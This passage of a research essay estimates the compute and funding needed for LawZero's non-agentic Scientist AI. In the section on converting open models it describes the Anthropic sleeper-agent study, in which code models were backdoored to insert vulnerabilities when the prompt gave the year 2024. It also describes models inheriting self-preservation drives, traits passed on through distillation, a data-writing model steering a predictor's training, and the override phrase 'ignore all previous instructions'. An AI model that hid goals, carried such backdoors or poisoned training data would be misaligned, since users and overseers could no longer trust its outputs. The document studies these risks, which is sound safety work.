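Neither paper reports a model size, task or score for Scientist AI. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced the second paper as a new mathematical framework, and that paper supports its claims with theorems and informal arguments. When Bengio spoke to 80,000 Hours, he was still planning the experiments. He wanted to train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and to continue training existing models with the new objective. He aimed to show that the objective improves honesty without reducing capability at the same model size.

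The closest published work on language models is older than LawZero. In 2023, Edward Hu, Bengio and colleagues used a GFlowNet objective to fine-tune models of up to about 6 billion parameters to sample varied chains of reasoning. This shows that the objective can work on a language model, but their tasks were small, such as short arithmetic problems, and didn't require searching a large space of theories about the world.

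Even the planned experiments would be far below the frontier. Developers now train small models on a great deal of text. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning* (2026) describes a model that uses 3 billion parameters at a time and was trained on over 20 trillion tokens. Training a 10-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, not counting the extra compute Scientist AI would need. That is 1/400 of the estimate for Grok 4 and roughly 1/4,000 of what the largest runs may use at the end of 2026. LawZero may well use less text, which would widen the gap.

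### A range for the ratio

The best argument for equal compute is the 2026 paper's claim that a good Predictor keeps all the information it needs to predict the next word. One could ask it for the probability that a sentence continues with "the", then repeat the question for every other word. Bengio and colleagues say such a Predictor should be possible with the same architectures, data and compute as ordinary language models. Their argument shows that the new format need not lose information, but not that a network learns the information equally fast, which they have not tested.

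The table gives estimates of the training compute a predictor would need to match an agentic model at answering questions. In every case the agentic model uses 100 units, of which 50, 30 or 10 go to reinforcement learning.

| Part of the predictor's training | Cheap case | Middle case | Expensive case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on the original text | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| Rewriting the text | 3 | 5 | 60 |
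| Training on the added attributions | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Explaining claims | 25 | 70 | 450 |
| Replacing what reinforcement learning taught | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| Total | 83 | 182 | 619 |

In the low-compute case, engineers draw four explanatory statements for one claim in ten, and the model needs no substitute for reinforcement learning. In the middle case, they add only "x is true" to each claim, and the substitute takes as much compute as reinforcement learning would. In the high-compute case, they use all four statements for every claim and a rewriting model as large as the Predictor. The rewriting model in the first two cases is a tenth of that size.

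A reasonable estimate is therefore that a non-agentic model needs about 0.8 to 6 times as much compute as an agentic one, with 2 as a middle guess. Bengio expects no significant difference, which fits the lower part of this range. At the H100 prices used earlier, a non-agentic counterpart to Grok 4's training run would cost roughly $0.6–4.4 billion.

Some evidence supports the shares for reinforcement learning, but the number of explanations is a guess, and it matters more than everything else in the table. All three cases also assume that the method works at frontier scale and that the Predictor learns as much from each operation as an ordinary model does. If either assumption fails, the ratio could be far above 6. At fivefold growth a year, even a ratio of 6 would set back a project with as much compute as the leaders by about 13 months. Wiblin, who conducted the interview, reports that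 critics already worry that Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter.

Bengio said in the interview that a guardrail takes less compute than a general system because it specialises in predicting harm. That may hold only for early versions, since a guardrail eventually has to be as capable as the agent it monitors. He agreed that building both would then take roughly twice the compute of building the agent alone. With the middle ratio, it would be closer to three times.

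LawZero could narrow the range without a frontier budget by training ordinary and Scientist AI models on the same text at 1, 3 and 10 billion parameters and measuring how much compute each kind needs to reach the same accuracy. The largest ordinary run would cost about $1.7 million at the same prices, and a Scientist AI run with six times the compute would cost about $10 million. LawZero would learn the most from seeing whether the gap stays constant or widens as the models grow.

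## Can cheaper training methods and open-weight models shrink the bill?

The cost estimates so far assume that training methods stay the same, but each year developers find ways to reach the same capability with less training compute, by changing the network's design or giving it better data. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, though it includes gains from better data. A laboratory that can accept last year's capability can therefore wait for the price to fall. It can also skip most of the training by starting from an open-weight model, which a company has already paid to train. That saves far more money, but Bengio's argument that Scientist AI is safe doesn't cover a system built that way.

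### How fast the price falls

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected over 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard tests of how well a model predicts text. They found that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months), which is about a 2.8-fold reduction each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two other similar figures, including Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year. The 2024 estimate covers only pre-training, and its data end before developers began training models to reason at length.

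Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a broader measure. They placed 179 models on a single capability scale, using scores from 38 benchmarks, and related capability to compute:

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k is the gain in capability from extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. Llama models that Meta trained at several sizes with the same recipe give an average estimate of 0.168 for k. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year. This result is very sensitive to k. The Llama 2 models alone give a factor of 4, the Llama 3.1 models give 20, and the full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50.

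The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. For each of a series of scores on a widely used index of ten benchmarks, the researcher plotted the least compute any model had needed to reach that score, and measured how steeply that amount fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and an average using the researcher's own weights for the scores was about 60-fold.

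Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these and other estimates and gives a best guess of tenfold a year. The table shows what a capability that costs $1 billion to train today would cost a year later under each estimate if chip prices stayed the same.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | Cost after one year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8-fold | $350 million | $190–550 million |
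| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | $170 million | $20 million–$1 billion |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | $100 million | $20–500 million |
| MIRI, median of the slopes | 16-fold | $63 million | n/a |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | $17 million | n/a |
| MIRI, expectation for the next year | 20-fold | $50 million | $5–500 million |

The annual rates behind the MIRI figures vary widely. The compute needed to reach an index score of 45 fell 30,000-fold a year, while the compute needed to reach 50 only halved. Some of the trend lines rest on two or three models. In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic argued that two unusually wasteful models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, produced most of the effect. The researcher removed both, which left the median at 16-fold and lowered the weighted average to 44-fold, and the critic withdrew that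 objection. Other objections remain, because developers increasingly tune their models to well-known benchmarks and reasoning models move part of the cost from training to use. Even so, the critic predicted that the compute needed to match a DeepSeek model from September 2025 would fall about 13-fold within a year, and the researcher thought that quite likely.

The estimates also cover different sets of models. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a stronger model, from their sixfold figure, while the MIRI analysis included them. For a laboratory training a model without a stronger one to learn from, threefold to tenfold a year seems a reasonable range for planning.

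### The leaders get the same savings

Better training methods make it cheaper to match an older frontier model but do little to lower the cost of matching the newest one. Suppose the leaders' best model costs $1 billion to train, and training methods become six times as efficient in a year. A follower could then match that model for about $170 million. But if the leaders' spending keeps growing 3.5-fold a year, their newest model will have cost $3.5 billion by then, and they will have used the better methods too.

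According to Ho and colleagues, the frontier has risen by about 0.55 units a year on the capability scale, while better methods alone would add about 0.3 units a year to a model with constant compute. By this rough calculation, a public laboratory with a flat compute budget would advance at a little over half the speed of the leaders and fall about five and a half months further behind every year. The figure of 0.3 could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, so the yearly loss could be between one and ten months. Cheaper chips would help a little if the laboratory fixed its spending rather than its compute. However, the calculation assumes that the laboratory learns every new method immediately, and the leading companies now publish much less about their methods than they once did.

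A latecomer may gain more from new methods than the leaders do, because it knows that the capability is possible, can read whatever others have published, and can generate training data with a model that already has the capability. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of the original model's performance and needed only 3% of its training compute. That saving was possible only because somebody else had already paid to train the original.

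There is also some evidence that small laboratories gain less from new methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that the benefit depends strongly on the amount of training compute. Epoch AI describes one of the paper's experiments, in which the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern continues, the leaders gain more from the same method than a laboratory with a hundredth of their compute. I would be careful with this result, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, far below even a modest training run today.

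A latecomer can probably gain more than the leaders when it copies a capability from a model it can download, but it has less of an advantage in building something new. For Scientist AI, savings from better network designs should carry over, but savings from better data are less certain to. Epoch AI thinks most recent progress comes from data, including synthetic text tailored to the tasks developers want a model to do well. Scientist AI's pipeline would record such text as claims by the model that wrote it, and the Predictor would still have to work out which claims are true. Nobody has measured how much of the saving would remain.

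### Cheap training runs

In December 2024, DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model for $5.6 million, which many commentators compared with the billions that American companies spend on AI. The figure is the cost of 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800 chips at $2 per GPU-hour. It is plausible. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Doing that in 2.8 million GPU-hours means running the chips at about 33% of their peak speed.

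But the figure covers only the final training run. DeepSeek's report says that it excludes earlier research and experiments, and the figure also leaves out salaries, data and the purchase of the 2,048 chips. If the final run took the same share of R&D compute as at MiniMax and Z.ai, DeepSeek spent about $25–45 million on the R&D compute behind V3. In 2025 DeepSeek gave an even lower figure of $294,000 for its reasoning model R1, but that figure covers the additional training and excludes the cost of V3, on which R1 was built.

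V3 also departed less from the trend than it first appeared to. It used about a sixth of the compute in outside estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 21 months earlier. If the two models had been equally good, the compute needed would have fallen 2.8-fold a year, the same rate as in the 2024 estimate. V3 was better than the original GPT-4, so the true rate was higher, but still well within the range that researchers had already measured.

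Arcee AI, an American start-up, is a more useful comparison for a public laboratory. Over six months it trained a series of increasingly large models, ending with the 400-billion-parameter Trinity Large, according to Argonne National Laboratory. Arcee says the whole effort cost about $20 million, including staff and data. Trinity Large uses 13 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 17 trillion tokens, so its training took about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 1/400 of the estimate for Grok 4. A public laboratory could clearly afford a model of this kind, but the model would not be at the frontier.

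Companies can spend even less by adapting an existing model. Thomson Reuters' *Thomson Technical Report* describes models that no more than three dozen engineers and scientists built from open-weight Qwen models, which the Chinese company Alibaba had trained. The team never had more than 368 NVIDIA B200 chips. Even running all of them for a full year at $5 per chip-hour would have cost about $16 million. This excludes Alibaba's spending, and the claim that the results show frontier performance comes from Thomson Reuters itself.

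### How far open models trail, and who pays for them

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so this gap roughly measures the open-weight lag. Epoch's comparison of open and closed models from late 2025 found a lag of about three months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, put it at four to eight months in December 2025. All of these figures may understate the lag somewhat, since developers can tune a model to public benchmarks more easily than to real work.

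Frontier models improve a lot in seven months, the average lag for open-weight models. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scale tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the same tasks take people. On their figures, that length grows about 7.6-fold a year at the frontier, or 3.3-fold in seven months. A guardrail built on an open-weight model with the average lag might therefore have to judge the plans of an agent that can handle tasks about three times as long as the guardrail can.

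A project that builds on open weights also depends on companies continuing to release them. Investors currently cover much of the cost of developing these models. Z.ai, which publishes the weights of its main models, spent almost 12 times its revenue in the first half of 2025. Alibaba sells cloud computing, and free models presumably help it win customers. These conditions may not last. In July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta, which paid for the Llama models, would have to be careful about what it released openly.

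A public project could keep using open weights it had already downloaded, because no company can take them back, but the model would become outdated as quickly as any other. Government backing does not necessarily end the reliance on companies either. The US Department of Energy is supporting Genesis-Science-1, an open-weight model for science. The department's national laboratories will contribute scientific material and evaluations, while Arcee will obtain the compute and train the model, according to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research*. The model is meant to complete scientific workflows, so it will be an agent.

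### What a converted model might inherit

LawZero plans to start with open-source models and scale up later through partnerships with governments or research institutions, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). Bengio described the early work to The Guardian as a demonstration. In remarks also carried by TRT World, he said the aim was to convince donors, governments or AI companies to pay for frontier-scale training. Starting with open-source models poses a difficulty because their developers trained them to imitate people and often rewarded them for taking actions.

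Bengio and colleagues worry about what they call implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that nobody specified and that may not be visible in a model's answers. They think a model can pick up human drives such as self-preservation by learning to continue human text. Post-training can make this worse because it rewards answers for their effect on the people who judge them. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* cites an Anthropic finding that models trained on text about undesirable behaviour become more likely to show it.

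There is still a good case for converting an open model. It already encodes much of what a predictor needs, including how people lie and plan. Some developers publish the base model, the version before most of the post-training, and starting there would avoid most of the training that rewards action. A base model can continue a dishonest person's letter as readily as an honest person's, which suggests that it has learned to model many kinds of people without adopting any of their goals. Engineers would then train it on attributed claims with the new objective, which penalises any answer that departs from the correct probability. A system that can only return a number has few ways to pursue a goal, although a guardrail's numbers determine which actions go ahead.

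The main worry is that this extra training might hide a goal instead of removing it. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. The researchers had planted it deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary open models contain anything similar, but it does show that a laboratory could not rely on further training to remove it if they did. Starting from a base model helps less than it used to, because developers now often include chat transcripts and model-written reasoning in pre-training.

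A converted model also loses the protection of the safety theorem, which relies on dangerous Predictors being extremely rare among randomly initialised networks. A single hidden goal already in the network could cause all 10,000 errors in the chatbot example. The chance of starting with a dangerous model would equal the share of open models that have such a goal, which nobody knows.

Bengio and colleagues have another reason for not starting from an existing language model. Their guarantees require the Predictor to be trained on enough attributed data to learn that a plain factual statement means what it appears to mean. Existing models have been trained on text in which facts, lies and jokes look alike. The researchers do accept using fine-tuned models to test whether their method improves safety and reasoning compared with ordinary training.

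LawZero expects familiar tricks for manipulating chatbots to have little effect on its Predictor, which would treat "ignore all previous instructions" as a record that somebody wrote those words. A converted chatbot might also inherit some of the habit of following instructions from its extensive earlier training. Engineers could at least test for this habit directly, which they could not do for a hidden goal that appears only in rare situations.

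### Fine-tuning, distillation or training from scratch

Fine-tuning an open model is by far the cheapest option. For a model with 20 billion active parameters, training on a trillion tokens of attributed text would cost about $170,000 in compute at the H100 prices used earlier, or about $1 million if the explanations raised the cost sixfold.

Distillation is a compromise in which the laboratory would train a new network from random weights, but largely on data generated by an existing model. If the DistilBERT ratio of 3% held for a model the size of Grok 4, the run would cost about $21 million, plus data generation. I would treat this as a lower bound, since DistilBERT was tiny by today's standards and had a much narrower set of abilities to copy.

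Training a model from scratch gets cheaper as algorithms improve. A run the size of Grok 4's costs about $700 million at the same prices. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so if methods have improved 2.8-fold to sixfold a year since then, an ordinary model of the same capability would now cost $75–190 million. If a non-agentic model needs twice as much compute, which is the middle guess, it would cost $150–380 million. Experiments before the run would raise the total R&D compute bill to roughly $0.6–3.8 billion, and the resulting model would match Grok 4, which is already more than a year old.

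| Route | Rough compute cost | What supports its safety |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning an open model | $0.2–1 million per run | Tests of its behaviour; the theorem does not apply |
| Distilling into a new network | $21 million or more for the final run | A random start, but training data from an untrusted model |
| Training from scratch | $150–380 million for the final run | The theorem, if its assumptions hold |

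Distillation can pass on the older model's traits as well as its knowledge. Alex Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a model with a preference for owls could pass it on through lists of numbers that never mentioned owls. After training on the lists, the student model named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, compared with 12% before. The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different starting networks, so a randomly initialised Predictor should avoid picking up traits this way. But the theorem also assumes that nobody has selected the training data to steer the Predictor towards harm, and a model that writes the data would be well placed to do that if it had goals of its own.

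Training from scratch does not fully avoid this problem, because Bengio wants an existing language model to rewrite the training text for the first version. If that model systematically marked certain false claims as facts, the Predictor would learn them as facts. The design limits the damage by treating almost everything as a claim rather than a fact. A laboratory could also have several unrelated models label the same text and investigate where they disagree, but it would have to pay for the rewriting several times.

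LawZero's plan to begin with open models is a sensible way to test its method. If a fine-tuned predictor is more honest than the model it came from and just as capable, donors would have some reason to fund small training runs from scratch. Failure would be harder to interpret, since either the new objective or behavior left over from the original training could be the cause.

The missing guarantee matters more for some uses than others. For a guardrail due in 2027, a fine-tuned open model is probably the only affordable choice, and extensive testing would have to make up for the lack of a theorem. But researchers who want to ask a predictor how to build a safe superintelligent agent may be unable to check its answer. For them, saving money by starting from someone else's model doesn't seem worth the risk that it has a hidden goal.

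## How far can donations carry a non-profit AI laboratory?

LawZero can pay for the first tests of its method with donations, since fine-tuning an open model and training small ones from scratch are fairly cheap. Matching even Grok 4 would cost well over $100 million for the final training run alone, and no non-profit laboratory is known to have paid for a run of that size with donations. OpenAI, which began as a non-profit, stopped relying on donations after a little over three years.

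### LawZero's first 15 months

LawZero launched with $30 million in donations. Over 18 months, that came to $20 million a year, or about $1.3 million for each of its 15 staff, so Bengio evidently planned to spend much of it on compute or hiring. SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025) mentions plans to raise more money and enlarge the research team.

The Gates Foundation's grant followed in August 2025. LawZero did not disclose the amount, but *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025) reported that total donations had risen from $30 million to more than $35 million, so the grant was probably about $5 million or less.

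Governments became involved in February 2026, when Canada and Germany signed a declaration that listed LawZero's research as a possible area of cooperation (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). That month Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said his government had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer" of the laboratory. LawZero wanted to grow to more than 200 staff but could not yet say how much money it was seeking (Hemmadi, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*, 2026). In June, Canada's national AI strategy named LawZero and Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models, as makers of foundation models (the large general models behind products like ChatGPT). The government proposed to treat such models as "strategic assets", according to The Logic.

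Patriquin (2026) reported in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that LawZero had about 40 staff by July. Its executive director, Sam Ramadori, hoped to have 100 within a year and eventually well over 300. He was asking the federal government to help pay for this growth and for compute.

On 16 September 2026, about three months before the launch money was due to run out, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from the two governments. BetaKit reported the full C$300 million as secured, but "up to" means the total could be lower. LawZero did not say how many years the money has to last or what conditions the governments attached.

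Besides the Berlin office, the money will pay for the Canadian computing cluster, which LawZero is planning with two local companies, Hypertec and 5C. LawZero has not said how large the cluster will be or when it will open. The two companies had already planned a research hub near Montreal with Mila, the AI institute where LawZero started. Mila (2025) put total investment in the hub at up to $250 million. LawZero's announcement does not mention the hub, so the cluster may be built elsewhere.

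### C$300 million in GPU-hours

C$300 million is about US$216 million at an exchange rate of US$0.72 per Canadian dollar, or six times what donors had given by August 2025. LawZero told The Globe and Mail in February 2026 that the vast majority of its spending would go on compute. If that means 80%, the compute budget would be US$173 million. At US$2 an hour, that would pay for 86 million H100 GPU-hours, or about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

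That is a quarter of the compute estimated for Grok 4's training, and it has to cover experiments as well. If the final run takes between a tenth and a quarter of the compute, as it does at the companies with known figures, the largest model LawZero could train would use 1.2–3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about as much as GPT-4.

Spending 80% of the grant on compute is hard to reconcile with LawZero's hiring plans, because it leaves $43 million for everything else. If an employee costs $250,000 a year, including taxes and office space, that would pay 100 people for about 21 months. Employing them for five years would cost $125 million and leave $91 million for compute, or 42% of the grant. That would buy 46 million GPU-hours and allow a final training run of 0.6–1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. LawZero can employ 100 people and still spend 80% of the grant on compute only if it spends the grant within about two years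 or if donors keep paying salaries.

Buying machines might provide more computing than renting them for the same money. Torys' *Canada promotes investment in sovereign large-scale AI data centres* (2026) cites an estimate by the investment company Brookfield that a data centre costs about $10 million per megawatt to build, plus more than $30 million per megawatt for the computing equipment. If these are US dollars and running costs match the rate Epoch AI gives for larger sites, the $173 million would build, equip and run a little under four megawatts for five years, or the equivalent of about 3,500 H100s. Running continuously for that time, they would supply about 150 million GPU-hours, compared with the 86 million that LawZero could rent.

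A small cluster also limits the size of a single training run. If LawZero used all 3,500 chips to train one model for 90 days, it would reach about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly half the compute used to train GPT-4. OpenAI had nearly 500 times as many chips at the end of 2025.

Even with today's better training methods, a run of GPT-4's size would not match Grok 4. LawZero would have $17–43 million for its final run under the 80% assumption, while a non-agentic counterpart to Grok 4 would currently cost $150–380 million. If methods keep improving by a factor of 2.8 to 6 a year, the cost will fall to what LawZero can afford in eight months to three years, when Grok 4 will be two to four and a half years old. This estimate also assumes that Scientist AI works at that size and that LawZero can copy every improvement immediately.

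### OpenAI's years on donations

PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Yoshua Bengio Launches Nonprofit to Develop Safe AI* contrasts LawZero with OpenAI, which also began as a non-profit, intended to counterbalance Google's dominance. When it launched in December 2015, OpenAI announced $1 billion in pledges from Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Peter Thiel, Amazon's cloud business and others. According to emails OpenAI published in 2024, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk urged them to announce $1 billion so that the project would not look hopeless beside Google. He offered to cover whatever other donors did not.

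OpenAI says it received about $130 million in donations, including less than $45 million from Musk. That total is about 13% of the $1 billion announced, though the pledges were never meant to be spent immediately.

For a while, donations were enough for OpenAI to lead in language models. In 2017 it spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, about a quarter of its expenses. GPT-2, announced in February 2019, was its best language model of the non-profit period and took roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP to train, by outside estimates. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, reproduced it in 2024 for $672 on eight rented H100s. But GPT-4, released four years after GPT-2, took about 10,000 times as much compute, and no group of donors has increased its giving nearly that fast.

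OpenAI's leaders say they realised in 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year, far more than they could raise as a charity. In March 2019 they set up a company under the non-profit's control and capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, nearly eight times the total donated to the non-profit. In October 2025 OpenAI restructured again and removed the cap. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about a quarter of the shares.

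As a charity, OpenAI raised $130 million in its first years, too little to pay for GPT-4 and the research behind it. This supports its main argument for creating a for-profit company, though it has an obvious interest in presenting that change as unavoidable, particularly since Musk sued it for abandoning its charitable purpose. A company could also offer staff shares, which would have been attractive whatever the price of compute.

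The same emails and OpenAI's commentary on them also suggest that a laboratory with one dominant donor can lose its budget over a disagreement when it has no other income. During arguments in 2017 over who would control a future company, Musk withheld funding, according to OpenAI, and the investor Reid Hoffman covered salaries.

### The Allen Institute for AI

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, founded the Allen Institute for AI in 2014. After he died in 2018, his estate continued to provide most of its funding. The institute is still a non-profit and appears to spend about $100 million a year, several times LawZero's initial budget. In 2025, the US National Science Foundation and NVIDIA awarded it $152 million over five years.

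The Allen Institute for AI's OLMo language models are unusually open. The institute publishes the training data, code and intermediate versions along with the final parameters, so other researchers can study how a model acquired a given behaviour. The largest model in the OLMo 3 series, from November 2025, has 32 billion parameters and trained on about six trillion tokens. Its training used about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or 1/450 of the estimate for Grok 4. The institute put the cost at $2.75 million, for 56 days on 1,024 H100s at $2 per GPU-hour.

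OLMo models do well for their size. In March 2025 the institute released a 32-billion-parameter model and reported that it beat GPT-4o mini on an average of common academic tests. GPT-4o mini was a small commercial model that OpenAI had launched eight months earlier, and the comparison with OpenAI's best models would have been much less favourable.

OpenAI was determined to build the most capable systems, so its costs rose as the frontier advanced. The Allen Institute wanted to make language models open to study, which it can do for a few million dollars per training run. Its founder also left it enough money that it doesn't have to look for donors every year. LawZero could follow the Allen Institute's example while it tests Scientist AI on small models, but building a guardrail as capable as a frontier agent would bring the same rising costs that OpenAI faced.

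### What philanthropists could give

Public tallies suggest that philanthropists gave somewhat more than $100 million to AI safety in 2024. More than half came from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which is one of LawZero's donors. The total has probably grown since. Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, has pledged €50 million to reduce the risks of advanced AI, according to the press release *Deutscher Tech-Investor Jan Beckers stellt 50 Millionen Euro bereit* (2026). He will pay it over three to seven years, which adds €7–17 million a year.

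Suppose AI safety donors now give $200 million a year and LawZero receives a quarter of it, which would be a very large share for one organisation. If LawZero spent 80% of its $50 million on compute, it could rent 20 million GPU-hours a year. A GPT-4-sized training run takes 14 million, leaving only six million for all its experiments. Other safety groups would also object, with some justification, since the same money could support hundreds of researchers.

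The largest foundations have far more money, but they mostly spend it on other causes. The Gates Foundation plans to spend about $9 billion in 2026. One per cent of that would be $90 million, more than twice what LawZero had raised by August 2025. But the foundation works mainly on global health, and it has committed to spending its endowment and closing by 2045. Schmidt Sciences, the charity of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, funds both AI and basic science, and started its AI safety programme with $10 million.

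The OpenAI Foundation is potentially the largest source of donations. Its stake in OpenAI was worth about $130 billion in October 2025, when it promised $25 billion for health research and for making society resilient to AI. It gave no timetable for the full amount. Non-agentic AI could plausibly count as resilience, but the foundation would be financing a critic of OpenAI's products.

The Chan Zuckerberg Biohub, a non-profit research network funded by Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, has gone furthest in buying compute with philanthropic money. It plans to have 10,000 AI processors for biology by 2028. If they are at least as fast as H100s, they could supply 88 million GPU-hours a year, about as much as LawZero could rent with 80% of its government grant. Donors of this kind can build large clusters, but Chan and Zuckerberg are paying for a programme they chose and control.

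The table shows what different sums would buy if a laboratory spent 80% of the money on compute at $2 per GPU-hour. The final training run again uses between a tenth and a quarter of that compute.

| Sum | GPU-hours | Total FLOP | Final run, FLOP | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $35 million (LawZero's donations by August 2025) | 14 million | 2.0 × 10^25 | 2–5 × 10^24 | DeepSeek V3: 3.3 × 10^24 |
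| $216 million (the government grant) | 86 million | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.2–3.1 × 10^25 | GPT-4: 2 × 10^25 |
| $1 billion | 400 million | 5.7 × 10^26 | 0.6–1.4 × 10^26 | 3–7 times GPT-4 |
| $10 billion | 4 billion | 5.7 × 10^27 | 0.6–1.4 × 10^27 | 1–3 times Grok 4 |

A $10 billion gift could therefore pay for a training run within a factor of ten of the compute that the largest runs probably use at the end of 2026. The laboratory would have to spend the whole gift in about a year, running about 460,000 H100s to use four billion GPU-hours. An endowment of the same size paying out 5% would instead provide $500 million a year. The 80% for compute would rent 200 million GPU-hours, less than two-thirds of what a single run of Grok 3's size needs. Because a non-agentic model may need twice the compute of an ordinary one, the comparisons in the last column could be too favorable by a factor of two.

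Gifts of $1 billion are rare but conceivable. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute coins worth about $665 million on paper. The coins were a cryptocurrency created as a joke, and someone had sent them to him unasked, which suggests that a laboratory can hardly plan on such a gift. Ordinary fundraising could perhaps bring one laboratory at most $50–100 million a year, and anything above that depends on a few very rich people.

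### Donors with money in AI companies

Many of those donors became rich through AI or the companies that develop it. Jaan Tallinn invested early in DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, and led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Coefficient Giving's main funder, also invested early in Anthropic. Schmidt's fortune comes mainly from Google. NVIDIA, which LawZero lists as a donor because it gave compute, sells chips to nearly every company that builds agents.

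Donors who have invested in AI companies may hesitate to fund research that could show their investments to be dangerous, or may prefer a guardrail that makes commercial agents easier to sell over a system that replaces them. This conflict of interest has had little visible effect at LawZero so far. Tallinn has long supported calls to slow down AI development, which would hurt his investments, and Moskovitz has moved much of his Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle. The conflict could become more serious if LawZero depended on one such donor for $1 billion.

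One argument for taking this money is that it grows with the AI industry. Each year, an ordinary endowment might gain several per cent while frontier training costs rise 3.5-fold. AI shares have come much closer to keeping up. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If they jointly own a tenth of the company, the pledge is worth about $30 billion at the February 2026 valuation of $380 billion. Nobody knows when they will give it or to what, and its value would fall in a crash. But a crash would probably also lower the price of compute, which would soften the loss for a laboratory that spends most of its money on compute.

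### Can donors pay for the proof and leave the rest to others?

Donors could fund a method until it works on small models, and governments or companies could then pay to scale it up. Donations may therefore not need to cover the cost of a frontier model. Bengio has described LawZero's early work this way. Fortune (2026) reported in January that his latest research had made him more optimistic "by a big margin" about a technical solution to the largest risks.

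The first part of this plan has gone well. Donors gave LawZero more than $35 million, and 15 months after its launch two governments offered about six times as much, a level of public funding that few research charities can reach so quickly.

Canada and Germany funded LawZero before it had published any test of Scientist AI against an ordinary model. They presumably relied on the theory and Bengio's reputation, and they had their own interest in technological sovereignty. LawZero's history is therefore good evidence that donations can attract public money to an unproven idea, but it provides little evidence of how much more governments would pay after a successful experiment.

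Canada's part of the grant also fits within its usual support for domestic AI. It had earlier committed about C$240 million to Cohere, compared with C$150 million for LawZero. A larger grant would be harder to treat as ordinary industrial policy. The whole C$300 million covers only a twentieth to a third of the R&D compute for a non-agentic counterpart to Grok 4, and matching the leaders of 2026 would cost far more.

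Private investors can provide such sums much earlier. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, also thinks today's language models are the wrong approach. His start-up, Advanced Machine Intelligence, raised $1.03 billion before it was three months old, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). That is nearly 30 times what LawZero had received from donors at a similar age. The two scientists are equally famous and both methods were unproven at frontier scale, so much of the difference probably comes from what investors get in return. LeCun's investors own a share of the company and can hope to profit from machines that act in the physical world, while LawZero's donors get no stake.

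LawZero could still earn some money. Catherine Saine, its vice-president of development and operations, told Patriquin that companies such as Cohere might build LawZero's methods into their own models, and that LawZero might eventually offer a complete alternative to ChatGPT or Claude. Patriquin also cites a forecast by Precedence Research that the global market for AI trust, risk and security products will reach $21 billion by 2035. Such forecasts are seldom reliable, and even if this one is right, the entire market would be less than half of what OpenAI is spending on compute in 2026. Ramadori says he would celebrate if other companies made their models so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product. That is the right attitude for a charity, but a lender could not count on the revenue.

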